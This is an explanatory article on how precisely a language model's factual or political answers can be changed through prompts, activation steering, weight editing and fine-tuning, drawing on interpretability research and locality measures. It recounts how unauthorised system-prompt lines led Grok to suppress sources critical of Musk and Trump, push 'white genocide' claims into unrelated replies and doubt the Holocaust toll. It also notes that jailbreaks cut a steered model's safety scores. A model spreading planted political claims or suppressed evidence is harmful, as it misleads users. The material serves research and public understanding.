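# How precisely can a neural network's political or factual answers be changed?

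## Where a model's answers can be changed, and what a precise change would be

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. People ask these chatbots factual and political questions. Sometimes a developer wants to change an answer because a new president has taken office, an old error has come to light, or the company wants its chatbot to take a different position on a disputed policy. Developers can write new instructions for the model, alter its internal activity, calculate new values for some of the numbers that make it up, or train it further. Any of these can change the answer, but keeping the model's other answers the same is harder. Researchers study this problem under several names, including model editing, steering and unlearning (removing something a model has learned).

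### From text to answer

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. They come from a fixed vocabulary that usually has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). The model replaces each token with a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and 126 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

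Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). For each token, attention scores how relevant the earlier tokens are and mixes in information from those with high scores, so the list for "wage" comes to reflect the "minimum" before it. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's list separately. These blocks hold about two thirds of the model's stored numbers, and much of the research on factual recall focuses on them.

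Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running list, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as a sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the list at the start, h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the contributions of the two parts of layer k. Because the contributions are summed, anything a developer adds at layer 20 becomes part of the input to every later layer.

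After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, a model that has read "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and small probabilities to thousands of other tokens. A program draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. The draw is usually random, so the same question can get different answers even though nothing inside the model has changed.

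A model computes its answers using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the model answers. The model computes activations afresh for each input, and the residual stream consists of these. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to make the correct token more probable. The resulting model continues text but does not follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and then, usually, human rankings of its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that post-training also accounts for a growing part of recent gains in ability. Nobody enters a position on the minimum wage at any point, so the model's position is whatever answer the finished weights make probable.

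### Directions, features and overlap

Researchers who look for concepts inside a model usually look for directions rather than single neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward block, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A direction is a fixed pattern across activations. Its strength is a single number, found by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the pattern and adding up the products. A direction that researchers take to stand for one concept is called a feature. Barez and colleagues require that a feature correlate with its concept and that raising or lowering the feature also change the behaviour that goes with the concept. They treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

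One tool for finding directions is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to predict a property from a model's activations, such as a politician's party from the activations on that politician's speeches. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need labels, is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues caution that many features found this way may play no causal part in what the model does.

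Overlap between feature directions makes precise changes harder. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. If two directions of length one overlap by 0.1 (the cosine of the angle between them), adding eight units of the first to the activations unintentionally raises the reading on the second by 0.8. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which describes a method for steering models towards a chosen language, acknowledges that even with its own technique, an edit that looks sparse in a dictionary of features can still affect several functions. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, however, and this kind of overlap does not determine how much any particular answer will change.

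### One request, followed through four places

Suppose a user asks a developer's chatbot whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and the chatbot replies that the effect is small. The developer wants it to reply that the effect is large and to answer everything else as before.

The easiest place to intervene is the input text. The developer can add a sentence such as "On questions about the minimum wage, say that an increase eliminates many jobs" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's words in every conversation. The weights stay the same, and deleting the sentence undoes the change. But the sentence is also present in conversations about soup recipes, where the model can attend to it too. In May 2025, a changed system prompt caused xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up South African politics in replies on unrelated subjects.

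A developer can also steer the model's activations without changing the text. The simplest method uses two sets of answers, one asserting large job losses and one denying them. The developer averages the model's activations over each set and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction w. While the model answers, a program adds w, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the activations h at a chosen layer and token. Turning the program off restores the old model. Goyal and Daumé write this operation as h ← h + αw in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, and 256 training examples were enough to find the directions in their experiments.

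Prompting and steering can have the same aim and still act differently inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt intervenes strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others. Popular steering methods do not reproduce this selectivity. If a developer used a constant push to change a model's answers about the minimum wage, it would affect a sentence about soup with the same force as a sentence about pay, unless the developer added a test for when to apply it.

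Knowledge editing changes the model's weights. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over neurons, Σ a_i v_i (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026, *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*). The activation a_i depends on the input and measures how strongly neuron i fires. The vector v_i is stored in the weights and determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. An editor finds the neurons that contribute most to the old answer and calculates new vectors for them. The change persists without extra computation per answer, but it takes effect in any text that makes those neurons fire, whatever its subject.

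The request also has to fit the method. Editing methods commonly expect a subject, a relation, an old object and a new one, as in *SCAN* (2026), a recent method for making many edits in a row. "President of Mexico" fits this format, but a judgement about how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates fits it poorly, because it comes in degrees and models express it in whole paragraphs.

Finally, a developer can change a model's answers by training it further. In fine-tuning, the developer writes several hundred questions about the minimum wage with the desired answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights until those answers become probable. This doesn't protect answers to other questions unless the developer includes some of those in the examples too. Training may change every weight, or the developer may use LoRA, which takes fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights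 and learns a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, that means 65,536 adjustable numbers at rank 8 instead of 16.8 million. The addition still acts on every input that passes through the layer, so the number of trained weights is a poor guide to how many answers will change.

The four places have more in common than their separate literatures suggest. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum that runs from volatile prompts through transient activations to rigid weights. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering, LoRA and direct changes to the weights into one formula. A layer computes Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights, h the incoming activations and b a fixed vector. Every intervention adds a shift to the result:

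Δh = m₁ ΔW h + m₂ Δb

Steering uses only the second term, so the shift is the same for every input. Changing the weight matrix uses the first term, so the shift depends on h. In principle, an editor could choose ΔW so that ΔW h is large for questions about the minimum wage and zero for questions about soup. Overlapping directions are a reason to doubt that the shift for soup questions will be exactly zero.

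### Target, scope and side effects

The target is the answer the developer wants to change. The scope is the set of questions whose answers are meant to change, including those whose answers follow from the new one. A change in behaviour outside the scope is a side effect. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is the degree to which behaviour outside the scope stays the same.

Deciding which other answers should change takes judgement. If the chatbot's new answer is that a higher minimum wage eliminates many jobs, its answer should also change when a user asks whether a café would hire fewer waiters after the minimum doubled, or the two answers would contradict each other. Researchers call such changes in related facts ripple effects. A new answer on rent control would be a side effect, because it does not follow from the new answer on wages, even if people who hold one view often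 hold the other. Questions about trade unions and the "living wage" are less clear, and two careful developers could disagree about whether those answers should change. Published tests mostly avoid this difficulty. *Knowledge Localization* (2024), for example, tests generalization on equivalent inputs and locality on unrelated ones, but has no separate test for logical consequences.

A model may also get worse in general, making more arithmetic mistakes or writing incoherent sentences. This loss of ability is also outside the scope, but researchers usually measure it separately, as *SCAN* does with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the other effects outside the scope, Goyal and Daumé ask whether behaviour closely related to the target is preserved, and then whether it is still preserved when users phrase their requests in hostile or unusual ways.

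The paper's own example is steering that makes models refuse fewer harmless requests. One method was designed to leave the refusal of harmful requests intact. On Llama-8B-Instruct, it lowered the MMLU score by about one point, and the safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.94. When a jailbreak (a text designed to get round a model's safeguards) preceded the same requests, the safety score fell from 0.55 to 0.30. A developer who had run only MMLU and the plainly harmful requests would have called the change precise.

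### The usual measures

Editing research reports three shares. Reliability is the share of target questions that the model answers in the new way, and generality is the same share for paraphrases of those questions. Locality, in the form that *MindBridge* (2025) gives it, is

locality = (out-of-scope questions with the same answer before and after) / (out-of-scope questions asked)

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) traces these three measures, which are still in use, to work from 2022. In the worked example of *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), an edited model scores a point for reliability if it names Claudia Sheinbaum as president of Mexico. Locality is scored by comparing answers to unrelated questions with the original model's answers. Any change counts against the edit, even if it corrects a mistake,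 and an edit that preserves the mistake gets the point.

Shares of this kind miss changes that stop short of a new answer. For those, researchers compare the old and new probabilities for the next token with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p_old ‖ p_new) = Σ p_old(t) · ln [p_old(t) / p_new(t)], summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose the old model gives "Yes" 90% and "No" 10% on a question about rent control, and the new one gives 60% and 40%. The most probable answer is still "Yes", so a locality test that compares only the top answers records no change, even though a user now gets "No" four times in ten instead of once. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.23. Hakimi and colleagues measure this divergence on random passages. They also check other passages that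 call for the same words as the edited one, and run standard tests of ability. The divergence doesn't account for meaning, so a shift from "big" to "large" can score as high as a shift from "Yes" to "No".

### Why a high score can mislead

A locality of 98% means that 20 out of 1,000 answers to unrelated questions changed. If the test questions represent what users ask, a chatbot that handles a million such questions a day would give 20,000 altered answers daily. The changes may also be concentrated in one subject. If 25 of the 1,000 questions concern employment law and all 20 changes fall among them, the model has changed four fifths of its answers on that subject while the overall score stays at 98%. Even if none of the 1,000 answers changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at the usual 95% confidence.

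The score depends heavily on which questions testers choose. They can't list everything outside the edit's scope, so they must fix a sample in advance, as *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, explains. Its example of a harder test comes from SERAC, an editing method whose developers chose out-of-scope questions for their similarity to the edited one. A score of 98% on such questions is much stronger evidence of a precise edit than 98% on random trivia. Because models can sample tokens at random, even an unedited model compared with itself can score below 100%, and a tester who ignores this will wrongly attribute the noise to the edit.

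Test results also depend on the form of the answer, which is one of several weaknesses in how researchers test edits. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten factual edits to Llama3-8B with ROME, a well-known knowledge-editing method. They first compared the original and edited models on yes-or-no questions about values and personality, and the probabilities hardly changed. They then let both models write freely. One language model described the differences between the texts, and another used that description to try to identify which model had written each new text.

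In free text, the edited model often strayed from the question to the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits had concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The difference between the models was moderate. The descriptions that passed the test distinguished them with an average score of 0.63 to 0.71, depending on the set of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reader could still notice the difference, although the yes-or-no test had shown almost no change.

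### Two claims that often travel together

Doubts about precise control rest on two claims. The first is that a network stores overlapping patterns that contribute to many answers at once, rather than a single belief about the minimum wage that a developer could find and replace. The second is that a developer who intervenes can't tell beforehand which other answers will change, or by how much. Barez and colleagues support a cautious version of the second claim. They write that locating a mechanism and confirming its role by experiment does not automatically let researchers control the behaviour reliably, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

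A change can be broad and still predictable. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering, LoRA and direct weight changes on two mid-sized models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each question they used a matched pair of answers, one leaning towards the intended concept and one leaning away. The ratio of the two probabilities measured the model's preference, and their sum measured its utility, or its ability to produce a sensible answer of either kind. Preference rose almost linearly at low strength and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as strength increased in either direction. The curves had similar shapes for all three methods, and simple formulas fitted them closely. A developer could use such a curve to estimate how much general ability a model will lose under a stronger change, but not to predict whether its answer on rent control will change.

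Pope and colleagues examined a version of Llama2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about values and personality, their method detected no difference from the original model in any of three runs. But when asked to complete sentences about people and other named subjects, the altered model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong roles or made up vague stories. The effect was weak and confined to this kind of prompt. After seeing it, Pope and colleagues could connect it with the removal of a cast of named characters.

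## Whether a network holds single beliefs that could be edited

People who doubt that a developer can change one answer and leave the others alone often begin with what a network contains. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. To edit a belief precisely, a developer needs an internal state that carries the belief's content, that the model uses wherever the content matters, and that the model uses for little else.
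2. For most contents, trained networks have no such state.
3. So developers cannot edit most beliefs precisely.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A "state" here can be a set of weights, an activation or a direction. For the minimum wage, it would be something like an entry for "small effect on employment". The model would use that entry when a user asks about the minimum wage, asks about hiring at a café or requests an essay on poverty, but not when a user asks about soup.

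A network might not have a separate state for each belief that a developer could edit. A belief could be spread across many states, in which case changing one of them would only partly change the answer. Or a single state could carry the belief along with much else, in which case changing it would alter other answers too. The evidence comes from attempts to find isolated states for a few kinds of content, mostly encyclopedic facts and everyday topics.

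### Tracing a fact to a place

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a way to test which activations a model depends on when it recalls a fact. They ran the same sentence through the model three times, using sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

In the clean run, a program records the activations at every layer and token. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle" before they reach the first layer, so the model loses much of the information about which building the sentence describes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In the restoration run, the program adds the noise again, but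 at one layer and one token it puts back the activation from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual. The effect of that activation is

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

If restoring one activation raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.401, its effect would be 0.4. Repeating the last run for every layer and token maps where the model carries information that can restore the answer.

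Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention blocks. From this they proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

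Tracing tests only part of what the argument for isolated states requires. It shows that an activation carries enough information to restore an answer, but it doesn't rule out that the activation carries other information too. According to Meng and colleagues, the feed-forward blocks take in a subject and output the properties that the model has memorized about it. The activation that helps produce "Seattle" may therefore also help answer questions about the tower's height or architect.

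Hase and colleagues tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They then used ROME, the editing method from the Tirana example, to replace each fact with a false one, trying the edit at nine layers. If editing worked by replacing a stored fact, it should have worked best where tracing located that fact.

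A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures, including whether an edit about Paris left the answer about Marseille unchanged. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained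 more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues explain that layers add to a running sum, so a change at one layer can override what several others contribute. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could hold any fact. If so, where a particular fact is stored depends partly on chance in training, and finding it does little to help an editor choose where to make the change. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing informative about how facts pass through a model. Their tests used short English prompts and models far smaller than current ones, and they warn that larger models or other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

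The finding partly supports the argument about isolated beliefs, because it counts against the picture of a developer who looks up a belief and overwrites it. But the edits did produce the new answers, often at layers where tracing had found little sign of the old ones. A developer can therefore change an answer without first finding the state that held it, which challenges the argument's premise that editing needs such a state. Whether these edits leave other answers unchanged is a separate question.

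### How much directions have to overlap

Superposition seems to give a more general reason to think that networks have no isolated states. In superposition, a network has more feature directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap. A short calculation shows how large the overlap has to be.

The activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, and a public set of sparse autoencoders for this model has 32,768 features per layer, eight times as many. Suppose that the features' directions were random and of length one. The overlap between any two of them would be zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Adding eight units of one feature would shift the reading on another by only about 0.13. But each feature has 32,767 others to overlap with, and the squares of those overlaps add up:

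Σ (overlap)² ≈ 32,767 × 1/4,096 ≈ 8

Arranging the directions differently would barely reduce this sum, because its average for directions of length one can't be lower than 32,768/4,096 − 1 = 7. If a model does use that many features, their total overlap must be large.

The calculation does not determine how the overlap is distributed. A total of 7 could mean that every feature overlaps very slightly with every other, so strengthening one would disturb all the others a little. It could also mean that each feature has exactly the same direction as seven others and is at right angles to the rest, so strengthening one would strengthen those seven unrelated features by the same amount and leave the others unchanged.

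Overlap also causes less interference when few features are active at once. If 50 random features are active at strength one, together they shift the reading on an absent feature by about √(50/4,096), or 0.11. The reading would be about 1 if that feature were present, so later layers can easily separate the two cases. Superposition therefore implies that a developer who adds a direction to the activations will slightly change the readings on many others, but not that a network's contents are inseparable.

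Learned directions are not random, however, and those for related concepts can overlap much more than random ones. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined three features of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, which respond to the philosophy of mind, to statements such as "as an AI", and to wonder at the cosmos. The pairwise overlaps were −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. With an overlap of 0.24, adding eight units of one feature raises the reading on the other by 1.9. A developer who changes an answer about the minimum wage should therefore worry more about side effects on related topics, such as pay, trade unions and rent control, than on unrelated ones.

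### Features as the missing units

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such overlapping directions into features. If they succeed, the isolated states do exist, and earlier researchers missed them because they studied single neurons and whole layers instead of features.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to test how far they could trust two claims by Anthropic, which develops Claude: that sparse autoencoders produce features people can interpret, and that developers can steer models with those features. They first reproduced successful examples of both. A feature in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

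Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and had the model complete a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The original model had written "coffin", but the steered one used other words, such as "casket". A feature for Morocco also responded to "morals" and "morsel". Another, supposedly for climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

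They also found five features for coffee in layer 18 alone. For each feature, they chose ten terms that fit its label, such as "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew" for a feature about wine and coffee, and measured how strongly all five features responded. The matching feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. Across the model's 32 layers, more than 150 features had labels that mentioned coffee. A developer who wanted to change how this model writes about coffee would not know which features to adjust, or how many.

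The five overlapping coffee features are a bigger problem for the argument than the "coff" feature, because they suggest that the concept has no single unit in that layer. The "coff" feature may be a good unit that a second language model labeled badly, a possibility Ronge and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe an Anthropic result in which a single San Francisco feature became two in a larger dictionary and eleven in a still larger one. According to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Paulo and Belrose showed that autoencoders trained on identical data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. If the units change with the size of the dictionary and the random start, they are at least partly products of the method.

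Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their examples rather than sampling at random. They argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough for concern in safety-critical uses. That is a fair warning, but their examples can't show what proportion of features fail, so they can't establish that networks lack isolated states for most contents.

When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed one of their three Qwen features at a time, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup and explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the instructions stayed grammatical but lost their content, with placeholders instead of ingredients and tools. A strict detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with only 6 of 2,400 after random changes that distorted the activations by the same amount. The three features could compensate for one another,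 and together they also supported writing that had nothing to do with philosophy or the cosmos. However, the combined change was large, at about 60% of the typical length of the activations, so the result is weak evidence about gentler interventions.

On the 2025 benchmark AxBench, features steered models less well than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) respond to this result in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the features' labels were the problem, so they took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each one separately. On Gemma-2-9B, these features steered about as well as LoRA for several of the sites, though still less well than a prompt. Results changed little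 without the one step that checked a feature's influence on the model's output, so good labels seem to account for most of the features' success.

This answers part of the criticism of features, but not the part that matters most for precise editing. AxBench scores whether the steered text is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the intended concept, but not whether answers on other subjects change. A feature can therefore score well even if the model also uses it for much else. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in finished products than in research.

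A feature also differs from a belief. The coffee feature makes a model write about coffee, but it doesn't contain a claim about coffee. Likewise, a clean feature for the minimum wage would let a developer make the subject come up more or less often. To change the model's answer about whether the minimum wage has a small or large effect on employment, the developer would need to edit a state that represents the claim, or the model's acceptance of it.

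### What would make a state a belief

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting a model's internal state as a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They want to know when it is useful to say that a model believes something, and they treat each condition as a matter of degree. They look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

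Their accuracy condition requires the marker to agree with the facts on questions where the model should know the answer. A marker can meet this condition by accident. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% of the time when the set also included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had detected a feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences but was not truth itself.

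Coherence requires the marker to be consistent with logic and meaning. If a model marks "a higher minimum wage eliminates many jobs" as true, it should mark the negation as false and a paraphrase as true. Use requires the marker to influence what the model writes. Researchers can test this by changing the marker from true to false and checking whether the model's answers change accordingly.

The remaining condition, uniformity, requires that the same marker work across subjects. It matters most for political answers because researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein give "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as an example of a claim that can't go into a test set, and the effect of the minimum wage on employment is similar. To find out what a model accepts about wages, researchers would have to find the marker using settled facts and assume that it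 works the same way for economics. There is weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negated sentences.

The better a model's states satisfy these four conditions, the less they resemble separate beliefs that a developer could replace one at a time. A model that met all four perfectly would have one marker of truth for sentences about cities, wages and soup alike, and a developer who shifted that marker for every input would change the model's answers on every subject. Coherence would also tie the claim about the minimum wage to many other claims.

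Philosophers have long said something similar about people. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine argued that experience never tests a belief by itself, only together with many others. Suppose an economist who thinks the minimum wage eliminates few jobs reads a study that reports large job losses. She can change her mind, or she can doubt the study's data, statistical method or choice of comparison region. Which belief she gives up depends on her other beliefs. Donald Davidson went further and held, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, that a "belief" that did not cohere with any others would not be a belief at all.

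Connections between beliefs do not by themselves prevent a limited change. If Quine is right, human beliefs are connected too, yet people often change their minds about a single matter. Someone who learns that a café has closed will stop recommending it but go on believing nearly everything else as before.

The comparison with people has a limit, though, because the connections Quine had in mind are reasons. If a new view on job losses leads someone to expect less hiring at a café, that expectation follows from the new view and belongs within the scope of the change. Quine's holism therefore makes the scope of an edit larger than the one sentence a developer had in mind. But it doesn't justify side effects from overlapping directions, which can also connect unrelated contents, as when suppressing features for philosophy and wonder ruined a soup recipe.

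### Changing answers without finding a belief

Precise editing also doesn't require an isolated state, because a model's answers can be changed without changing any belief that people think produces them. The developer in the minimum-wage example wants different answers to certain questions, and could get them by placing a separate classifier in front of the chatbot to detect questions about the minimum wage. When the classifier detects one, a second program supplies the new answer. The original model handles everything else with its weights, activations and instructions unchanged, so the only side effects are on questions that the classifier wrongly flags.

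There can still be many of those mistakes. Suppose users ask a million questions a day, and 1,000 of them are about the minimum wage. The classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. The chatbot then gives 950 new answers where the developer wanted them and 999 where the developer didn't. More than half of the changed answers are mistakes, even though locality, measured on the other questions, is 99.9%.

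A network could also contain such a rule. A neuron in a feed-forward block contributes little unless its input matches a stored pattern closely enough. For example, an idealized neuron might store the direction for the minimum wage and have a threshold of 0.5. A sentence about the minimum wage gives a reading of about 1, so the neuron fires. A sentence about soup with 50 random features active typically gives a reading within 0.11 of zero, and the reading would exceed 0.5 only about three times in a million. The threshold therefore removes almost all the effect of the overlap that made isolated states look impossible.

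Related subjects are more likely to trigger the neuron by mistake. If a sentence about unions and rents activates three features that each overlap with the minimum wage by 0.24, the reading is 0.72, and the neuron fires. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would prevent this, but the neuron would then miss questions that mention the minimum wage only indirectly. In this simple model, side effects are rare overall and occur mostly on related subjects.

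A rule of this kind changes answers without giving the model a new view. If a user asks how many waiters a café would hire after the minimum wage doubled, and the rule doesn't recognise the question, the model gives its old answer. The same could happen when a long essay on poverty turns to wages. The developer can widen the rule, but would have to anticipate each such situation. Making the new claim take effect wherever it is relevant does require one part of the premise, that the model uses a state wherever the content matters. Even then, the model can use that state for many other things, as long as the change to it depends on the subject.

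So the argument does not establish its conclusion. The evidence that networks lack isolated states is suggestive for the facts and topics researchers have examined, but thin for political claims. The premise that precise editing requires such states is false if the aim is to change answers to questions that a rule can recognise. The argument still supports a narrower warning that locating a fact, or finding a feature with the right label, does not by itself give a developer grounds to expect a precise change. The developer has to test the model's other answers to find out whether the change is precise.

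An edit can be precise even if the network has no isolated state for the belief, as long as something in the model's activations, or in a classifier outside it, differs reliably between the questions whose answers should change and those whose answers shouldn't. Questions about the minimum wage are easy to separate from questions about soup, but may be hard to separate from questions about the "living wage".

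## Changing a model's politics through its instructions

The easiest way to change a model's answers to some questions but not others is to describe those questions in the system prompt and rely on the model to recognise them. For example, a developer can write, "When users ask whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, say that the effect is large." Companies have changed their chatbots' politics this way, and most of the public evidence comes from Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X.

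### Why an instruction has no built-in boundary

A classifier in front of a chatbot decides once per question whether the new answer applies. A system prompt contains no such switch. Its words become part of the text that the model continues, so they enter the calculation of every token in every reply. If s is the system prompt, q the user's question and t₁ to t_n the tokens of the reply, then

P(reply | s, q) = P(t₁ | s, q) × P(t₂ | s, q, t₁) × … × P(t_n | s, q, t₁ … t_{n−1})

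The instruction s appears in every factor, whether the question q is about wages or soup, and the formula has no separate term for whether s is relevant. If s makes little difference to the answers to unrelated questions, the model must have learned this in training.

Attention does part of this work. For each new token, it converts the relevance scores of the earlier tokens into shares that add up to one:

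share of token i = exp(score_i) / Σ exp(score_j)

No token's share of the attention is exactly zero. Suppose the instruction takes up 20 tokens and the rest of the conversation 1,000. If all the attention scores are equal, the instruction gets 2% of the attention. If its tokens' scores are four points higher than the others, it gets 52%, and if they are five points lower, it gets about 0.01%. So the instruction's influence fades gradually, and the developer doesn't set the scores that determine where it fades.

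Small influences can also add up over a long reply. If an instruction gave each token a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a digression onto its subject, a 300-token reply would digress 26% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). The first stray words would then make others more likely. Well-trained models usually digress much less often than this, because post-training teaches them to ignore instructions that don't apply.

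A developer can write a limit into the instruction, such as "only when the user asks about the minimum wage". But the model still has to interpret whether that limit covers a question about the "living wage" or a request for a café's business plan. An instruction about manner, such as "be blunt", isn't limited to any subject. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts." His comment to a reporter doesn't establish how often the imprecision matters.

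### Two unauthorised sentences

In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that Grok had temporarily ignored such sources. He said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

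The line worked as written, but its wording was broader than its apparent purpose because it excluded evidence instead of prescribing an answer. Taken literally, it would rule out an article on vaccines that mentions the accusation against Musk in passing, so Grok's answers would also lack that article's facts about vaccines. Nobody appears to have tested whether that happened. When Nolan asked Grok about Musk for her article, it replied that he does amplify disinformation, which is consistent with the line's deletion having restored the old behaviour.

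The change in May was far more visible. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of the Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, and Grok answered, then wrote about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. The technology site VentureBeat reported that Grok could also bring up the subject when asked why enterprise software is hard to replace. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 am on 14 May, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company didn't release the wording.

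Grok's behavior is the best-known example of an instruction spreading to unrelated topics, but without the prompt's wording, it is hard to say what went wrong. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Grok's own account, in which the prompt told it to accept "white genocide" as real and to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated". The article warns that Grok is not a reliable source on this, since language models often invent plausible text. If the account is accurate, Grok followed the instruction exactly, and whoever wrote it meant it to affect unrelated answers. If the real instruction covered only questions about South Africa, the model applied it far outside its scope.

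The same unauthorised change may also have affected what Grok said about the Holocaust. When asked how many Jews the Nazis killed, Grok expressed doubt about the figure of six million. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this reply to the change, while The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, wrote that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. If they were, a sentence about South Africa in the prompt had altered an answer about the Holocaust. Readers would have been much less likely to trace that answer to the prompt than they were to trace a paragraph on South Africa under a baseball score.

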